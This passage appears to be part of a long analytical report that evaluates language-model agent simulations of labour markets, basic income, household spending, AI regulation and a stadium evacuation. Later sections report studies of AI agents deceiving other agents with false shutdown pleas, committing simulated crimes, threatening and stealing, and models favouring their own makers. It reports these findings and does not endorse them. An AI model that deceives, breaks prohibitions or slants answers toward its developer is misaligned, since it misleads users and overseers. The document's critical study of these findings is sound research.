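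The simulation leaves out most of what keeps people from training, such as childcare, evening shifts, or bad memories of school. It also makes the expected return on training very high. At the 47 per cent success rate under the subsidy, each attempt has an expected gain of 0.47 × 21 − 0.53 × 5, or about 7 per cent of pay.

With the subsidy, attempts to upgrade rose from 3,289 to 3,836 and successes from 1,673 to 1,807, or about four extra attempts for every extra success. Hu and colleagues add that the success rate improved as the policy continued, from 43.5 to 46.7 per cent. Those rates come from 37 successes in 85 attempts and 36 in 77, which appear to cover only the poorest tenth of workers. A change of one fewer success and eight fewer attempts is no evidence of improvement. The number of workers in highly exposed jobs was about 50 times as high with the subsidy as without it, but there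 was only one such worker without it.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that readers should treat the results as "mechanism-based evidence rather than validated forecasts" of Chinese pay. They list the missing firms and vacancies among the limitations, warn that other models or prompts may give different results, and report that the subsidy did not clearly reduce the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of overall inequality. However, they also call the framework an effective tool for policy makers.

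Even the mechanism needs more support, because comparing runs with and without AI does not show whether the pay rules or the anxious wording in the prompt produced the result. Running the pay rules with neutral wording, and the anxious wording without the pay rules, would separate the two. Rerunning everything with 4 per cent in place of 54 would be just as easy.

### A basic income for simulated Texans

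The most prominent American trial of a basic income grew partly out of concern about AI and jobs. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, the project was driven by Sam Altman's belief that AI may make some form of basic income necessary, and OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments.

Piao and colleagues compared their AgentSociety experiment with this trial. They ran their simulated economy twice with a population modelled on Texas. In one run, every agent received $1,000 a month from step 96. Over the next 24 steps, these agents spent more than those in the other run and scored lower on a standard depression questionnaire. Piao and colleagues report that these differences resemble the effect seen in Texas and conclude that the resemblance validates the simulation's realism.

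The comparison covers only the direction of two effects. It is easy to predict that people will spend more when they receive $12,000 a year, and a formula that assumes they spend half of any extra income would pass the same test. The simulation was also run only once with the policy and once without, so we can't tell how much the difference would vary by chance.

The trial's results are more mixed. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and a control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. The first group spent more. Their well-being was higher in the first year but then returned to the control group's level. If a step in AgentSociety is a month, which would fit its monthly decisions about work and spending, the simulation ran long enough to show the gain fading. Depression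 and well-being are different measures, but an evaluator should still check whether the simulated benefit faded too.

Participants' income from other sources also fell by about $2,000 a year, which Vivalt and colleagues interpret as a moderate reduction in work. Whether people work less is perhaps the most disputed question about basic income. Piao and colleagues could have addressed it, since AgentSociety's agents decide how much to work, but they compared only the simulation's spending and depression results with the trial's.

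Even if the simulated effect matched the trial's in size, the match would need careful interpretation, because the payments went to scattered individuals on low incomes in the trial and to everyone in the simulation. Evaluators could also choose a trial that suits their result. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the share of people in work rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. Evaluators could cite that average if their simulation predicted more work, or Vivalt and colleagues if it predicted less. The team should therefore name its comparison trial before it runs any simulations.

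### Labour models with vacancies

Hu and colleagues' study leaves out employers by choice, since other simulators include them. In the simulated economy of *AgentEconomist* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), firms look for particular skills, and supply and demand determine wages and employment. The paper mainly evaluates whether the system helps economists develop good research ideas, so its evaluation provides little evidence about how real labour markets behave.

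Conventional agent-based models have represented vacancies for years. *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) uses one that follows American workers across 464 occupations. Survey data from 2010 to 2017 determine how likely workers are to move from any one occupation to another. Three parameters, the same for every occupation, set the rate at which workers lose their jobs, the rate at which vacancies open, and the probability that a worker stays in the same occupation. The model introduces an automation shock after 30 simulated years and tracks employment, unemployment, vacancies and demand in each occupation.

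Lopes Alves and colleagues ran the model with many combinations of parameter values, rather than relying on one value for each parameter from the literature. They then trained a neural network to infer from the model's output which parameter values could have produced it. The result is a range of plausible values for each parameter, with the more probable ones marked. Using this method in Hu and colleagues' study would replace the fixed 54 per cent with a range, and the forecast of the pay gap would become a range as well.

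Lopes Alves and colleagues had no suitable historical series, so they generated the "observed" data with the model itself, using parameters they already knew. The method recovered those parameters, which shows that the estimation works if the model is right, but provides little evidence about the real labour market. This is a sensible first test, because a method that fails on artificial data will not work on real data.

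Such a model cannot account for the wording of a retraining offer, and this one does not track wages. It also assumes that workers affected by automation will move between occupations as people did in the 2010s, but an official can find that assumption in the documentation, dispute it and change it. I expect the number of vacancies to matter more than a worker's written reasons in estimating how many displaced workers find jobs, and a team that leaves out vacancies should explain why.

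### Twelve million households

Some recent systems are so large that readers may mistake their size for evidence. *S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 million artificial personas based on household surveys. In the main application, 12 million simulated Chinese households each decide twice whether to make a large purchase on credit, once with a credit limit of 20,000 yuan and once with a limit of 30,000. A compact language model picks from a list of options, and a separate ledger calculates each household's cash, debt and repayments month by month. The whole exercise took about four hours on 14 processors.

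The ledger is a strength because it stops simulated households from spending money they do not have. The decisions are harder to trust. On survey questions it had not seen, the model chose the respondent's answer 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for always choosing the most common answer to each question. Much larger general-purpose models scored lower than that simple rule (68.9 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash and 63.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), though they were better than the rule at identifying less common answers.

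The results depended heavily on the language of the input. In a smaller test based on 207 household records, Li and colleagues raised the purchase price and the credit limit by half. Average consumption rose by 17,148 yuan with the scenario in English and by 1,194 yuan with the same scenario in Chinese. The households were Chinese, but the run with 12 million of them used English. Li and colleagues disclose this difference and conclude that the wording of the input is part of the model.

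In the large run, all 2,364,307 households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase at both credit limits. Li and colleagues say the age pattern needs checking against real spending before anyone uses it to forecast demand. The result also shows that simulating more agents can add little information, since two million agents that all behave the same way provide about as much as one.

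In a separate test against real data, Li and colleagues simulated 1,060 urban households during China's income tax cut of October 2018 and compared forecasts of annual spending with what the households actually spent. The most accurate model had an average error of 51,312 yuan, compared with 52,421 yuan for assuming that each household would spend what it had spent before. That assumption beat the other eleven decision rules they tested. The test was also easier than it sounds, because two-thirds of every forecast consisted of the household's earlier spending and only the last four months were simulated.

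The same model, the most accurate of the twelve, got the tax cut badly wrong by the standards of ordinary economics. The cut gave households an average of 221 yuan over the period, and the model lowered their consumption by 904 yuan. A conventional calculation for a rational household gave an increase of 250 yuan. A ministry that picked the model with the smallest forecasting error would therefore have concluded that cutting taxes makes people spend less. Nobody observed the true effect on these households, so the conventional calculation is only a benchmark.

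No one in these households loses a job to AI, and Li and colleagues leave changes in employment to future work. The ledger would be useful for studying how long displaced workers could pay their rent, but only if better evidence supported the households' decisions.

### A back-test from 2023 to 2026

Teams can now test labour simulations against the record since the end of 2022, when chatbots came into wide use. Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) provide a template in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, although they tested direct forecasts, not simulated workers. They gave language models an index of American job advertisements in 55 sectors for 2020 to 2023 and asked them to forecast it for the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025. Structured instructions made the forecasts more stable, and telling the model to answer as, for example, a personnel manager improved forecasts of some short-term trends.

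A simulated labour market could follow the same plan with an earlier start:

1. The team builds the population and sets every rule from figures that were public on 31 December 2022.
2. It registers the outputs that count, such as quarterly employment and median pay by occupation and age group.
3. It runs the simulation to the end of 2026, several dozen times with AI shocks and as often without.
4. It files rival forecasts for the same quarters: no change, a continuation of each occupation's earlier trend, a rule-based model with vacancies, and a direct forecast by the same language model.
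5. Someone outside the team compares all of them with the official statistics, scoring changes since 2022 and not levels, because most of next year's employment is simply this year's.

The first step alone would take Hu and colleagues a lot of work. Their simulation uses average wages from 2024, an unemployment rate for 2025 and an index of AI exposure from 2026. They would have to remove all of these, along with any rule they chose because of what happened after 2022.

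A back-test can be informative even before anyone runs it. If 54 per cent of workers in highly exposed jobs leave each year, only about 10 per cent of them remain after three years. These workers made up 19 per cent of the employed at the start of Hu and colleagues' simulation, so the rule implies that about 17 per cent of all workers would have left highly exposed jobs between the beginning of 2023 and the beginning of 2026. Employment statistics by occupation should clearly show a change that large. If they don't, the rule is wrong, at least for that period.

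Passing is harder to interpret, because interest rates, the end of the pandemic and changes in trade also affected employment during these years. Only the run with AI shocks can be compared with real data, since nobody observed the same economy without AI. The nearest substitute is to compare occupations that had similar trends before 2023 but differ in exposure to AI. Predicting the difference between them is a much better test of a simulation than predicting total employment, although exposed occupations may also be unusually sensitive to interest rates.

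The value of a match also depends on which outcome is compared. Job advertisements react quickly, but employers can post fewer of them without dismissing anyone. Osborn and colleagues' second dataset, from the World Economic Forum, relies heavily on employers' reports and expectations about AI-related occupations, so a simulation that matches it may only be reproducing those expectations.

### When the model already knows what happened

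A language model trained in 2026 was trained on text about the job market of 2023 to 2025, and withholding later figures from the prompt does not remove them from the model. The forecast may look better than it is, and the simulated workers may behave as if they had foresight. An agent playing an illustrator in January 2023 may retrain at once because the model was trained on what illustrators later wrote about image generators, which real illustrators could not have read at the time.

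Using a model whose training ended in 2022 would solve this, but such models are so much weaker than current ones that we would learn little from the result about the simulator a ministry would use. Disguising the country and the dates is of limited help, because a sudden boom in chatbots is easy to recognise even when those details are changed.

Li and colleagues ran a more direct check on 64 of their households. They added the name and date of the tax reform to the prompt without changing the household's situation. This changed 42 of 128 spending choices by the smaller of two models and 16 of 128 by the larger. Adding a note about what later happened to spending changed 57 and 38 choices respectively. In a separate test without household profiles, moving the policy from 2018 to 2031 changed none of the selected answers. Li and colleagues point out that these tests measure how the models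 react to such information, not what they learned in training. A team simulating jobs can run a similar test with a true note about employment in 2025 and a false one. If the agents' decisions follow the note, what the model learned in training could influence them too.

The most convincing evidence comes from the date on which the model's training data end. Suppose they end in June 2025. The team can calculate how far the simulation beats the simple trend forecast before that date and after it:

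drop in advantage = (trend error − simulation error) before the date − (trend error − simulation error) after it

If the simulation beats the trend forecast by 3 percentage points up to June 2025 and by 0.2 points afterwards, most of its earlier success probably came from memory. Comparing it with the trend forecast partly allows for the possibility that the later period was harder to predict. The later period will be short, so an evaluator needs monthly data from several countries to draw firm conclusions. The evaluator also has to check that the developer did not update the model with newer text after the stated date.

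The simulation's designers also know what happened, and using a model with an earlier training cutoff doesn't change that. Even a team that doesn't intend to cheat can pick an exposure index that fits because it remembers which occupations shrank. Only forecasting quarters that have not happened yet fully prevents this. A ministry that expects to need such a simulation in 2028 can ask competing teams to deposit their 2027 forecasts now, along with the code, prompts and exact model version.

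## Judging simulations of AI regulation

Researchers can eventually check a labour simulation against employment statistics, but they can rarely check a simulation of AI regulation against real outcomes, because many of the rules it examines are new or still only proposals. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation whose assumptions fit into one small table, so readers can work out which results came from the assumptions and which from the language models.

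### A game between a regulator, a developer and a user

The game has three agents, and each makes one choice. The user adopts an AI system or doesn't, the developer follows the safety rules or breaks them, and the regulator enforces the rules or doesn't. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) had already analysed this game without language models.

The table shows what each actor earns if the user adopts the system, using Buscemi and colleagues' values for the case where enforcement is cheap and unsafe AI is harmful. The letter r is the reward the government pays a regulator for catching a violator.

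| Developer's choice | Regulator's choice | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Violates | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 + r |
| Violates | Does not enforce | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user stays away, complying still costs the developer 0.5 and enforcing still costs the regulator 0.5. All other payoffs are then zero.

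If there is no reward, the regulator earns more by not enforcing the rules, whatever the developer does. Without enforcement, the developer earns more by violating them (4 against 3.5). The user would then lose 0.4 by adopting the system, so the user doesn't adopt it and all three earn nothing. A heavier penalty for violations would change nothing, because no regulator would impose it. In a milder version, unsafe AI still gives the user 0.8, so users adopt it and developers keep violating the rules.

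A reward above 1 makes it worthwhile to catch violators, but only while there are violators to catch. Alalawi and colleagues express the regulator's incentive as

gain from enforcing = x(1 − y)(r − v) − c

where x is the share of users who adopt, y the share of developers who comply, v the cost of imposing a penalty (0.5) and c the cost of enforcement (0.5). If everyone adopts and the reward is 2, enforcement pays only while more than a third of developers violate the rules. Once fewer do, regulators relax, violations return, and regulators start enforcing again. Alalawi and colleagues found such cycles when they ran the equations.

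Under conditional trust, users know the regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. A lax regulator then earns nothing instead of 4, so the regulator does better by enforcing the rules even without a reward. Developers in turn do better by complying (3.5 against 2.5), and users gain 4. But if enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, a regulator loses 1 by enforcing the rules on compliant developers, and the arrangement breaks down.

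This result depends on how the regulator is funded. In the game, regulators receive their funding of 4 only when users adopt AI, as they might through a tax on sales. With a fixed budget of 4, a regulator facing compliant developers would earn 3.5 by enforcing and 4 by not enforcing, no matter how discerning the users were. An official who knows the planned agency will have a fixed budget can therefore reject the conclusion without running a simulation.

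### What the language-model agents did

Buscemi and colleagues put the payoffs into prompts and had one language model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, play all three actors. The agents could not talk to one another. The table shows the main tendencies in single-round games.

| Condition | Game theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional trust, cheap enforcement | No lasting enforcement; users adopt only if unsafe AI still benefits them | Users mostly stay away, though regulators often enforce | Much like GPT-4o |
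| Unconditional trust, costly enforcement | Even less enforcement | Users mostly stay away | Adoption, compliance and enforcement |
| Conditional trust, cheap enforcement | Adoption, compliance and enforcement | Adoption, compliance and enforcement | No adoption, compliance or enforcement |
| Conditional trust, costly enforcement | Cooperation breaks down | More cooperation than the theory predicts | No adoption, compliance or enforcement |

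Conditional trust led to more cooperation in the simulations with GPT-4o but destroyed it in those with Mistral Large. A ministry deciding whether to publish its regulator's enforcement record would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which model it used.

Playing ten rounds changed the results again. With GPT-4o, the developer and regulator agents started out cooperative and became less so, while the user agents' trust stayed low. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation dipped in the early rounds and then recovered. The paper's results and discussion contradict each other on whether Mistral's user agents adopt AI in repeated games with conditional trust, so an evaluator should set that case aside.

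Buscemi and colleagues also ran the one-round game with conditional trust, cheap enforcement and harmful unsafe AI after giving one of the three agents a personality, such as a user who avoids risk or a regulator who demands verification. With either model, the main outcome was nearly always no adoption, no compliance and no enforcement. The researchers suggest that specifying personalities makes results more repeatable. But GPT-4o's encouraging result had evidently depended on leaving the agents' personalities unspecified, whereas real regulators and companies have personalities of some kind.

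The list of settings omits the number of games played under each condition, so readers cannot judge how much the results might vary by chance.

### What came from the payoffs and what from the models

Buscemi and colleagues advise governments to keep the cost of regulation manageable and give regulators an incentive to enforce the rules. The advice is sensible, but it follows from the payoff table, and the language-model agents add little support because they received the same payoffs in their prompts.

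The warning that conditional trust may damage cooperation comes from the language models. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the agents responded both to the payoffs and to views about regulation in their training text, such as public distrust of AI and the laxer attitude of some developers. If so, the agents' distrust partly reflects public commentary on AI regulation, and the warning is closer to the result of an opinion survey than to an estimate of what a rule would do.

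They also argue that the game is too new for the models to have learned its outcome, unlike the classic games that models often recognise. But models could still bring existing attitudes to a new game. A simple test for this would keep the payoffs and replace the AI regulator, developer and user with a food inspector, a restaurant and a diner, or with players A, B and C. Any change in behaviour would come from the wording.

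Modellers also choose the structure of the game. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as checking an AI system less often, and concludes that making checks cheaper matters for getting developers to build trustworthy systems. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2026) adds the media as a fourth actor. In the original game, users already know how good the regulator is, but in practice someone has to find out and tell them.

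### Why regulation is harder to simulate than consumer choice

A shop that simulates a price rise has records of earlier ones, and its errors about individual customers may partly cancel out. But a rule for the most advanced AI systems applies to only a handful of companies, and one of them can decide the outcome. Suppose a safety agreement survives only if all five leading companies keep to it. A simulation that correctly predicts what each company will do 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 59 per cent of the time.

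The mathematics of the regulation game suits large populations better than small ones. Alalawi and colleagues assume 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators in their calculations for finite populations. Members of each group tend to copy more successful members of the same group. A country with a single AI regulator has no group of regulators to copy one another, though its officials may learn from other countries. Buscemi and colleagues instead use one agent to represent the average of each population, which leaves out competition between developers.

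Other simulations have agents play whole institutions. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), for example, one agent may be the Treasury and another Parliament. The program that resolves their actions must not introduce corruption or favour an outcome, which is a good safeguard against built-in results. But a one-agent parliament can't split along party lines, and such a split may decide whether an AI bill passes.

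Companies also respond to rules in ways that the simulation's designer did not list. The developer in the regulation game can only comply or violate. Alalawi and colleagues note that real companies might move to escape burdensome rules. Buscemi and colleagues make the same point and add that compliance could become a selling point. A company might also train a model just below the size at which a rule applies. Adding these options to the simulation would help, but the designer would then need to know how readily companies use them, and for a new kind of rule there may be no human data on that.

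The economist Robert Lucas made a more general form of this objection in 1976. Economists at the time predicted the effects of policies from statistical relations in past data. Lucas argued that these relations depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy can change them. Companies make purchases sooner if they think a tax credit for investment will soon end, but have less reason to hurry if they think it will last. A model fitted to years of temporary credits would give wrong predictions for a permanent one.

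The same could happen with AI incident reporting. Suppose reporting is voluntary, and the companies with the best safety teams report the most incidents. A language model trained on text from this period may learn to associate frequent reporting with careful companies. If a new law then fines companies for each incident they report, careful companies may report less, and the association may disappear or reverse.

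The evidence so far gives little reason to rely on language-model agents' ability to read a new law and respond to it, although defenders are right that a fitted equation lacks this ability. GPT-4o and Mistral Large responded to conditional trust in opposite ways, and some of the models Bin Tareaf tested contributed less to the common pot when they could punish one another, whereas people contribute more. Lucas wanted economic models to be based on things that a policy does not change, such as people's preferences. A payoff table comes closer to this than a persona does, provided that the payoffs are right and the table includes any changes the policy makes to them.

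### Whether models favour their makers

The rule being simulated may cover the company that built the language model used in the simulation. Recent studies have found that some models favour their makers, although neither of the two described here tested a simulation of regulation.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked for comments in 25 ways, and other models scored how favourable the answers were. After allowing for differences between models and between stories, they found that models from four companies were more favourable to their own maker. The difference was 15 per cent of the full scale for xAI (about 0.6 points on the study's five-point scale), 8 per cent for DeepSeek, 5 per cent for Anthropic and 4 per cent for OpenAI. They found no such effect for Google, Meta or Alibaba.

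Only two of the 25 prompts asked about regulation, and the published estimates combine all 25. One DeepSeek model answered that an allegation against DeepSeek was no reason to regulate the company more. Finke and Casper picked that answer as an extreme example, so it doesn't show the model's usual response.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, telling them that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Many of the biases in the study were small, and Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

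A model's simulated companies or regulators might behave differently when a rule covers the model's maker, but this concern is still untested. Comparing how a model treats its maker and its maker's rivals would miss a bias shared across the industry. A rule for all leading AI developers affects all of their interests, so their models might all lean the same way.

A team could look for a shared bias by simulating the same rule, with the same payoffs, for AI companies and for medical device makers. It would run both simulations with some models from companies that the rule covers and some from developers that it doesn't. If only the regulated companies' models make the rule look worse for AI than for medical devices, officials have reason to suspect a bias. The team should also run one version with invented company names and another with real ones, because a model may react to its maker's name.

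### Comparisons with human experts

Military wargames allow language models' decisions to be compared with those of experts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with language models that played the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. There was considerable agreement between the experts' and models' choices, but the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices also depended on which model was used and on whether it decided directly or first wrote a discussion among the players. The simulated discussions were implausibly harmonious, and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

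The models in that study are old, and a military crisis differs greatly from a dispute over audit rules. But simulations of regulation could have the same problem, and much in them depends on disagreement inside a company. For example, a safety team may want to report an incident that the legal department would rather keep quiet. If the simulated colleagues agree too easily, the simulation can miss the argument that determines what the company does.

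Experts playing a game are an imperfect standard too. A former regulator who plays a regulator faces no budget cuts or angry ministers, and experts may act as they think a responsible official should. But their choices would at least show which of two conflicting models comes closer to informed human judgement.

The game used by Buscemi and colleagues would suit such a test, because it is short and the two models' results differ clearly. Former regulators, company staff and consumer advocates could play it in 40 groups of three, half of them with conditional trust. Suppose 60 per cent of the groups with conditional trust reach full cooperation, and 20 per cent of the others do. The difference would be 40 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 28. That estimate would be too imprecise to establish the size of a policy's effect, but it would show the effect's direction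 in this game.

### When the simulated agents stand for AI agents

Some rules govern AI agents themselves, such as agents that negotiate prices for companies. If a simulation of these rules uses the same agents that operate in the market, it tests the actual participants, and researchers can repeat it as often as they can afford.

The AI agents in a regulated market change quickly. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) models a market with two AI agents and a regulator who chooses the rules. Each new language model adds behaviors that the regulator did not choose and that the model's developer may not have designed for that market. A rule that worked with last year's models therefore needs testing again with the new ones.

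A rule's effect can also depend on the environment. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery. Letting them make their own rules raised the rate at which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when there were too few fish to support everyone.

The best-known recent experiment of this kind, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The agents had to earn credits to stay alive, and could propose laws and vote on them. They had more than 120 tools, including ones for punching, stealing and arson, all of which the rules prohibited. The towns differed only in the language model behind the agents. Four towns used a different model each, and the fifth mixed all four.

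| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The crime totals come from Huxiu's *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭。* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, and the other figures come from Akkil and colleagues. For the mixed town, their breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes instead of 352, so an evaluator would need to check what each total includes.

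Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up "several times" but report one representative run for each, so the table describes five runs. They say the general outcome was the same each time but the numbers varied, and they make no statistical claims about which model is better. The headline of Angelo (2026) in *Fortune* nevertheless called Claude "the safest".

Each run again counts as one observation. If "several" means three, and all the agents in the Grok town died each time, the true probability of this outcome could still be as low as 37 per cent, because an event with that probability happens three times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. If thirty runs had all ended this way, the lower limit would be about 90 per cent.

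More runs would not show whether the models behave this way in other settings. The prompt told agents that they could regain influence by asserting "social dominance through physical interactions", but also that physical violence was criminal. The instructions for one role included "manufacture productive conflict". All the towns had these instructions, so they cannot explain the differences by themselves. But the crime totals partly measure how each model handled contradictory instructions, and the models might differ much less in a market without them. The comparison also set a mid-sized Claude model against versions of the other models built for speed or low cost, and Grok ran without step-by-step reasoning.

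The ranking also depends on the measure. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told others that it had run out of credits and would shut down, when the records showed it still had some. The count can exceed the number of distinct lies, because a false plea sent to five agents counted as five deceptions.

In the mixed town, one Claude agent threatened another agent once and stole from it twice, after that agent had repeatedly burned down buildings, including the Claude agent's home. The same character had broken no rules in the all-Claude town. Grok agents broke fewer rules in the mixed town, where violations made up 0.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 4.6 per cent in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it. However, Grok ran all ten characters in its own town but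 only three in the mixed one, so the mix of roles it played changed as well as the agents around it. Rotating the models through the roles would separate the effect of the role from that of the other agents.

One clear case is enough to show that an agent can follow the rules when it interacts with copies of itself and break them when it interacts with different agents. A regulator who sees such a case has good reason to ask for tests that include other developers' agents. But one case doesn't show how often such an agent would break the rules of a real market, and it doesn't justify banning a particular model from one.

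Akkil and colleagues also recommend having the software block forbidden actions, because a model may not follow a written prohibition. A regulator could compare the two methods in a simulated market by banning a type of trade in the agents' instructions in some runs and having the software reject it in others. The real market could use the same software, so a finding that the block works would apply there more directly than a finding about simulated people would. The regulator would still have to check whether agents find another way to make the same trade.

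## What happened when officials used such simulations

The simulations of jobs and AI rules described so far were research exercises. The best-documented case of officials acting on the results of an agent simulation concerned evacuating a stadium. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes this work, which was done with the emergency-preparedness team at Carnegie Mellon University from May 2024 to August 2025.

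### Five versions of one simulation

Five officials took part: three directors, responsible for disaster recovery, the university's reputation and its social media, and two preparedness specialists. They usually started from last year's plan and discussed improvements. After each major event, they wrote a report on what had worked and what had failed. They did not promise to use the simulation's results.

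| Version | Agents | What it simulated | What the officials did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Students who receive a lockdown announcement and pass on their reading of it online | Doubted its use, because they had no way to check it |
| 2 | 500 | Students leaving a simplified stadium after a graduation ceremony | Listed what was missing, such as aisles, disabled people and volunteer coordinators |
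| 3 | 3,000 | The same with realistic seating and bottlenecks, coordinators and the official severe-weather message | Used recordings to train coordinators for the May 2025 ceremony |
| 4 | About 13,000 | Also relatives and friends, whom students look for before they leave | Judged that it matched an ordinary ceremony |
| 5 | About 13,000 | Severe weather and bomb threats, with different exits, announcements and coordinator positions | Adopted two proposals and sent a third for review |

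Between the third and fourth versions, the researchers watched the real ceremony. More than half the people there were relatives or friends, and the worst congestion formed near the family seats as students went to find them. The earlier versions included no families, so the recordings used to train the coordinators left out the main cause of the congestion they would face.

In the final version, GPT-4.1 chooses each agent's destination from a list of twelve and writes its messages to friends and family, while hand-written rules move the agents. The team measured how long it took for 80 per cent of the agents to get out. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner, close to where students and families got stuck, cut that time by 23 per cent in the severe-weather scenario. Moving the coordinators, one of the officials' main ideas, made little difference. A specialist suggested a gate behind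 the stage instead of the northwest exit, but the team dropped that idea after it proved less effective in the simulation.

The proposal for a northwest exit went to a formal feasibility review. The officials adopted the other two proposals, which were to train coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones during a localised threat, and to use different procedures for different kinds of emergency. Li and colleagues published no estimate of what either adopted change would achieve and did not test whether any of the changes made people safer.

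### Why the officials came to use it

Li and colleagues conclude from this history that the officials used the simulation only where they could check it against something they knew. The officials were worried about misinformation, but the social media director pointed out that much of the talk in an emergency happens in private channels the university can't see, so the team abandoned the first version. Once the officials had seen the simulation get a familiar situation right, they were willing to use it for unfamiliar ones.

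Mistakes in the early versions were useful because they prompted the officials to mention things that had not come up in interviews. One specialist, seeing every agent walk at the same speed, asked about people with disabilities, who might need an exit with a ramp. The surroundings mattered as much as the agents, because fluent agents in a vaguely drawn stadium looked convincing, which made it harder to tell what the simulation could not show.

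The officials' requirements and the simulation developed together, and results led to action mainly where the officials had the authority to act. Local police take command in a bomb threat, so the team could not fully carry out some of the changes. The disaster-recovery director also corrected the researchers' vocabulary, saying these were "process changes" because the policy, to protect life and property, had not changed.

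### From an ordinary exit to a bomb threat

These findings explain why officials trusted the simulation but don't show that the trust was justified. The disaster-recovery director said the simulated exit "mirrored the 20 minutes" of the real one and that this gave the team "some baseline trust". The team then used the simulation for emergencies that nobody had observed.

A simulation's match with a routine exit supports its results about an emergency only if the same behaviour drives both. The stadium layout, crowd size and position of the family seats stay the same in an emergency, but fear changes, as does people's willingness to obey a stranger in a vest or leave without their relatives. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no chance to observe behaviour under an active threat.

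The program's rules help show which results depend on which behaviour. The benefit of the northwest exit comes largely from distance and congestion, so it has a fair chance of holding in a real evacuation. But the program identifies the nearest exits for every agent, while frightened people may head for the entrance they used. The new exit would help less if few of them knew about it.

The finding that moving coordinators makes little difference has weaker support. When a group passes close to a coordinator who recommends a different exit, the program gives it a 50 per cent chance in each round of stopping to reconsider. Agents near a coordinator also walk a third faster. The researchers report no measurement behind either number. An ordinary ceremony could hardly have provided one for emergencies, because people strolling out to take photographs have little reason to follow instructions.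 The simulation might have matched the routine exit just as well with a figure of 10 or 90 per cent. Rerunning the emergency scenarios with those values would show whether the conclusion depends on the 50 per cent figure, and a drill could provide a better estimate.

The match was also a matter of judgement. Three officials compared the simulation with what they remembered, and the paper shows a photograph of the crowd beside a picture of the simulated one, with congestion in the same area. People who have run the event for years are much better judges than the paid raters in many academic studies, but these officials did not compare exit times or counts at each gate. The paper doesn't report how many runs the 23 per cent is based on.

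No one ran a conventional crowd model for comparison. Fixed rules already move the agents, so a conventional model might have identified the same exit. Li and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. They chose language-model agents because officials found that the officials' usual planning exercises treated everyone as a "blank human" with no family, role or opinion.

### Training, discussion and prediction

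The officials used the simulation in three ways, and each needs different evidence. A training video has to show coordinators the kind of problem they may meet, and it can do that even if its timings are wrong, though leaving out the families was a serious gap. The simulation worked well as a prompt for discussion because it led the officials to doubt their own idea of moving the coordinators and to consider exits they had not planned to open. The 23 per cent is a predicted treatment effect that nobody has checked against a real evacuation.

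The university handled this sensibly. The two changes it adopted immediately were cheap and easy to reverse, and an experienced official could have justified them without a simulation. The change to the stadium itself had to go through a separate review.

All of this happened at one institution, with five officials who worked closely for more than a year with the researchers, who both built the simulation and judged how useful it had been. The researchers expect similar success where situations are routine, recurring and observable, officials control the things they want to change, and the results can be stated in practical terms, as with hospital beds or disrupted train services. They are more doubtful about national security, long-term climate adaptation and online misinformation. Most AI policy looks closer to this second group. For example, AI layoffs don't come in yearly waves that a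 labour ministry could use to check its simulation before trying out a new benefit.

Other documented uses by public bodies are hard to find. Li and colleagues wrote that they knew of no policy makers who had made such systems part of their work. They described the field, which includes simulations of epidemics, as almost entirely academic demonstration. PwC staff simulated COVID-19 restrictions in the United Arab Emirates after the measures had been taken, so the simulation could not have changed them. Agencies may have used such tools without publishing an account.

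### An election simulation from 1960

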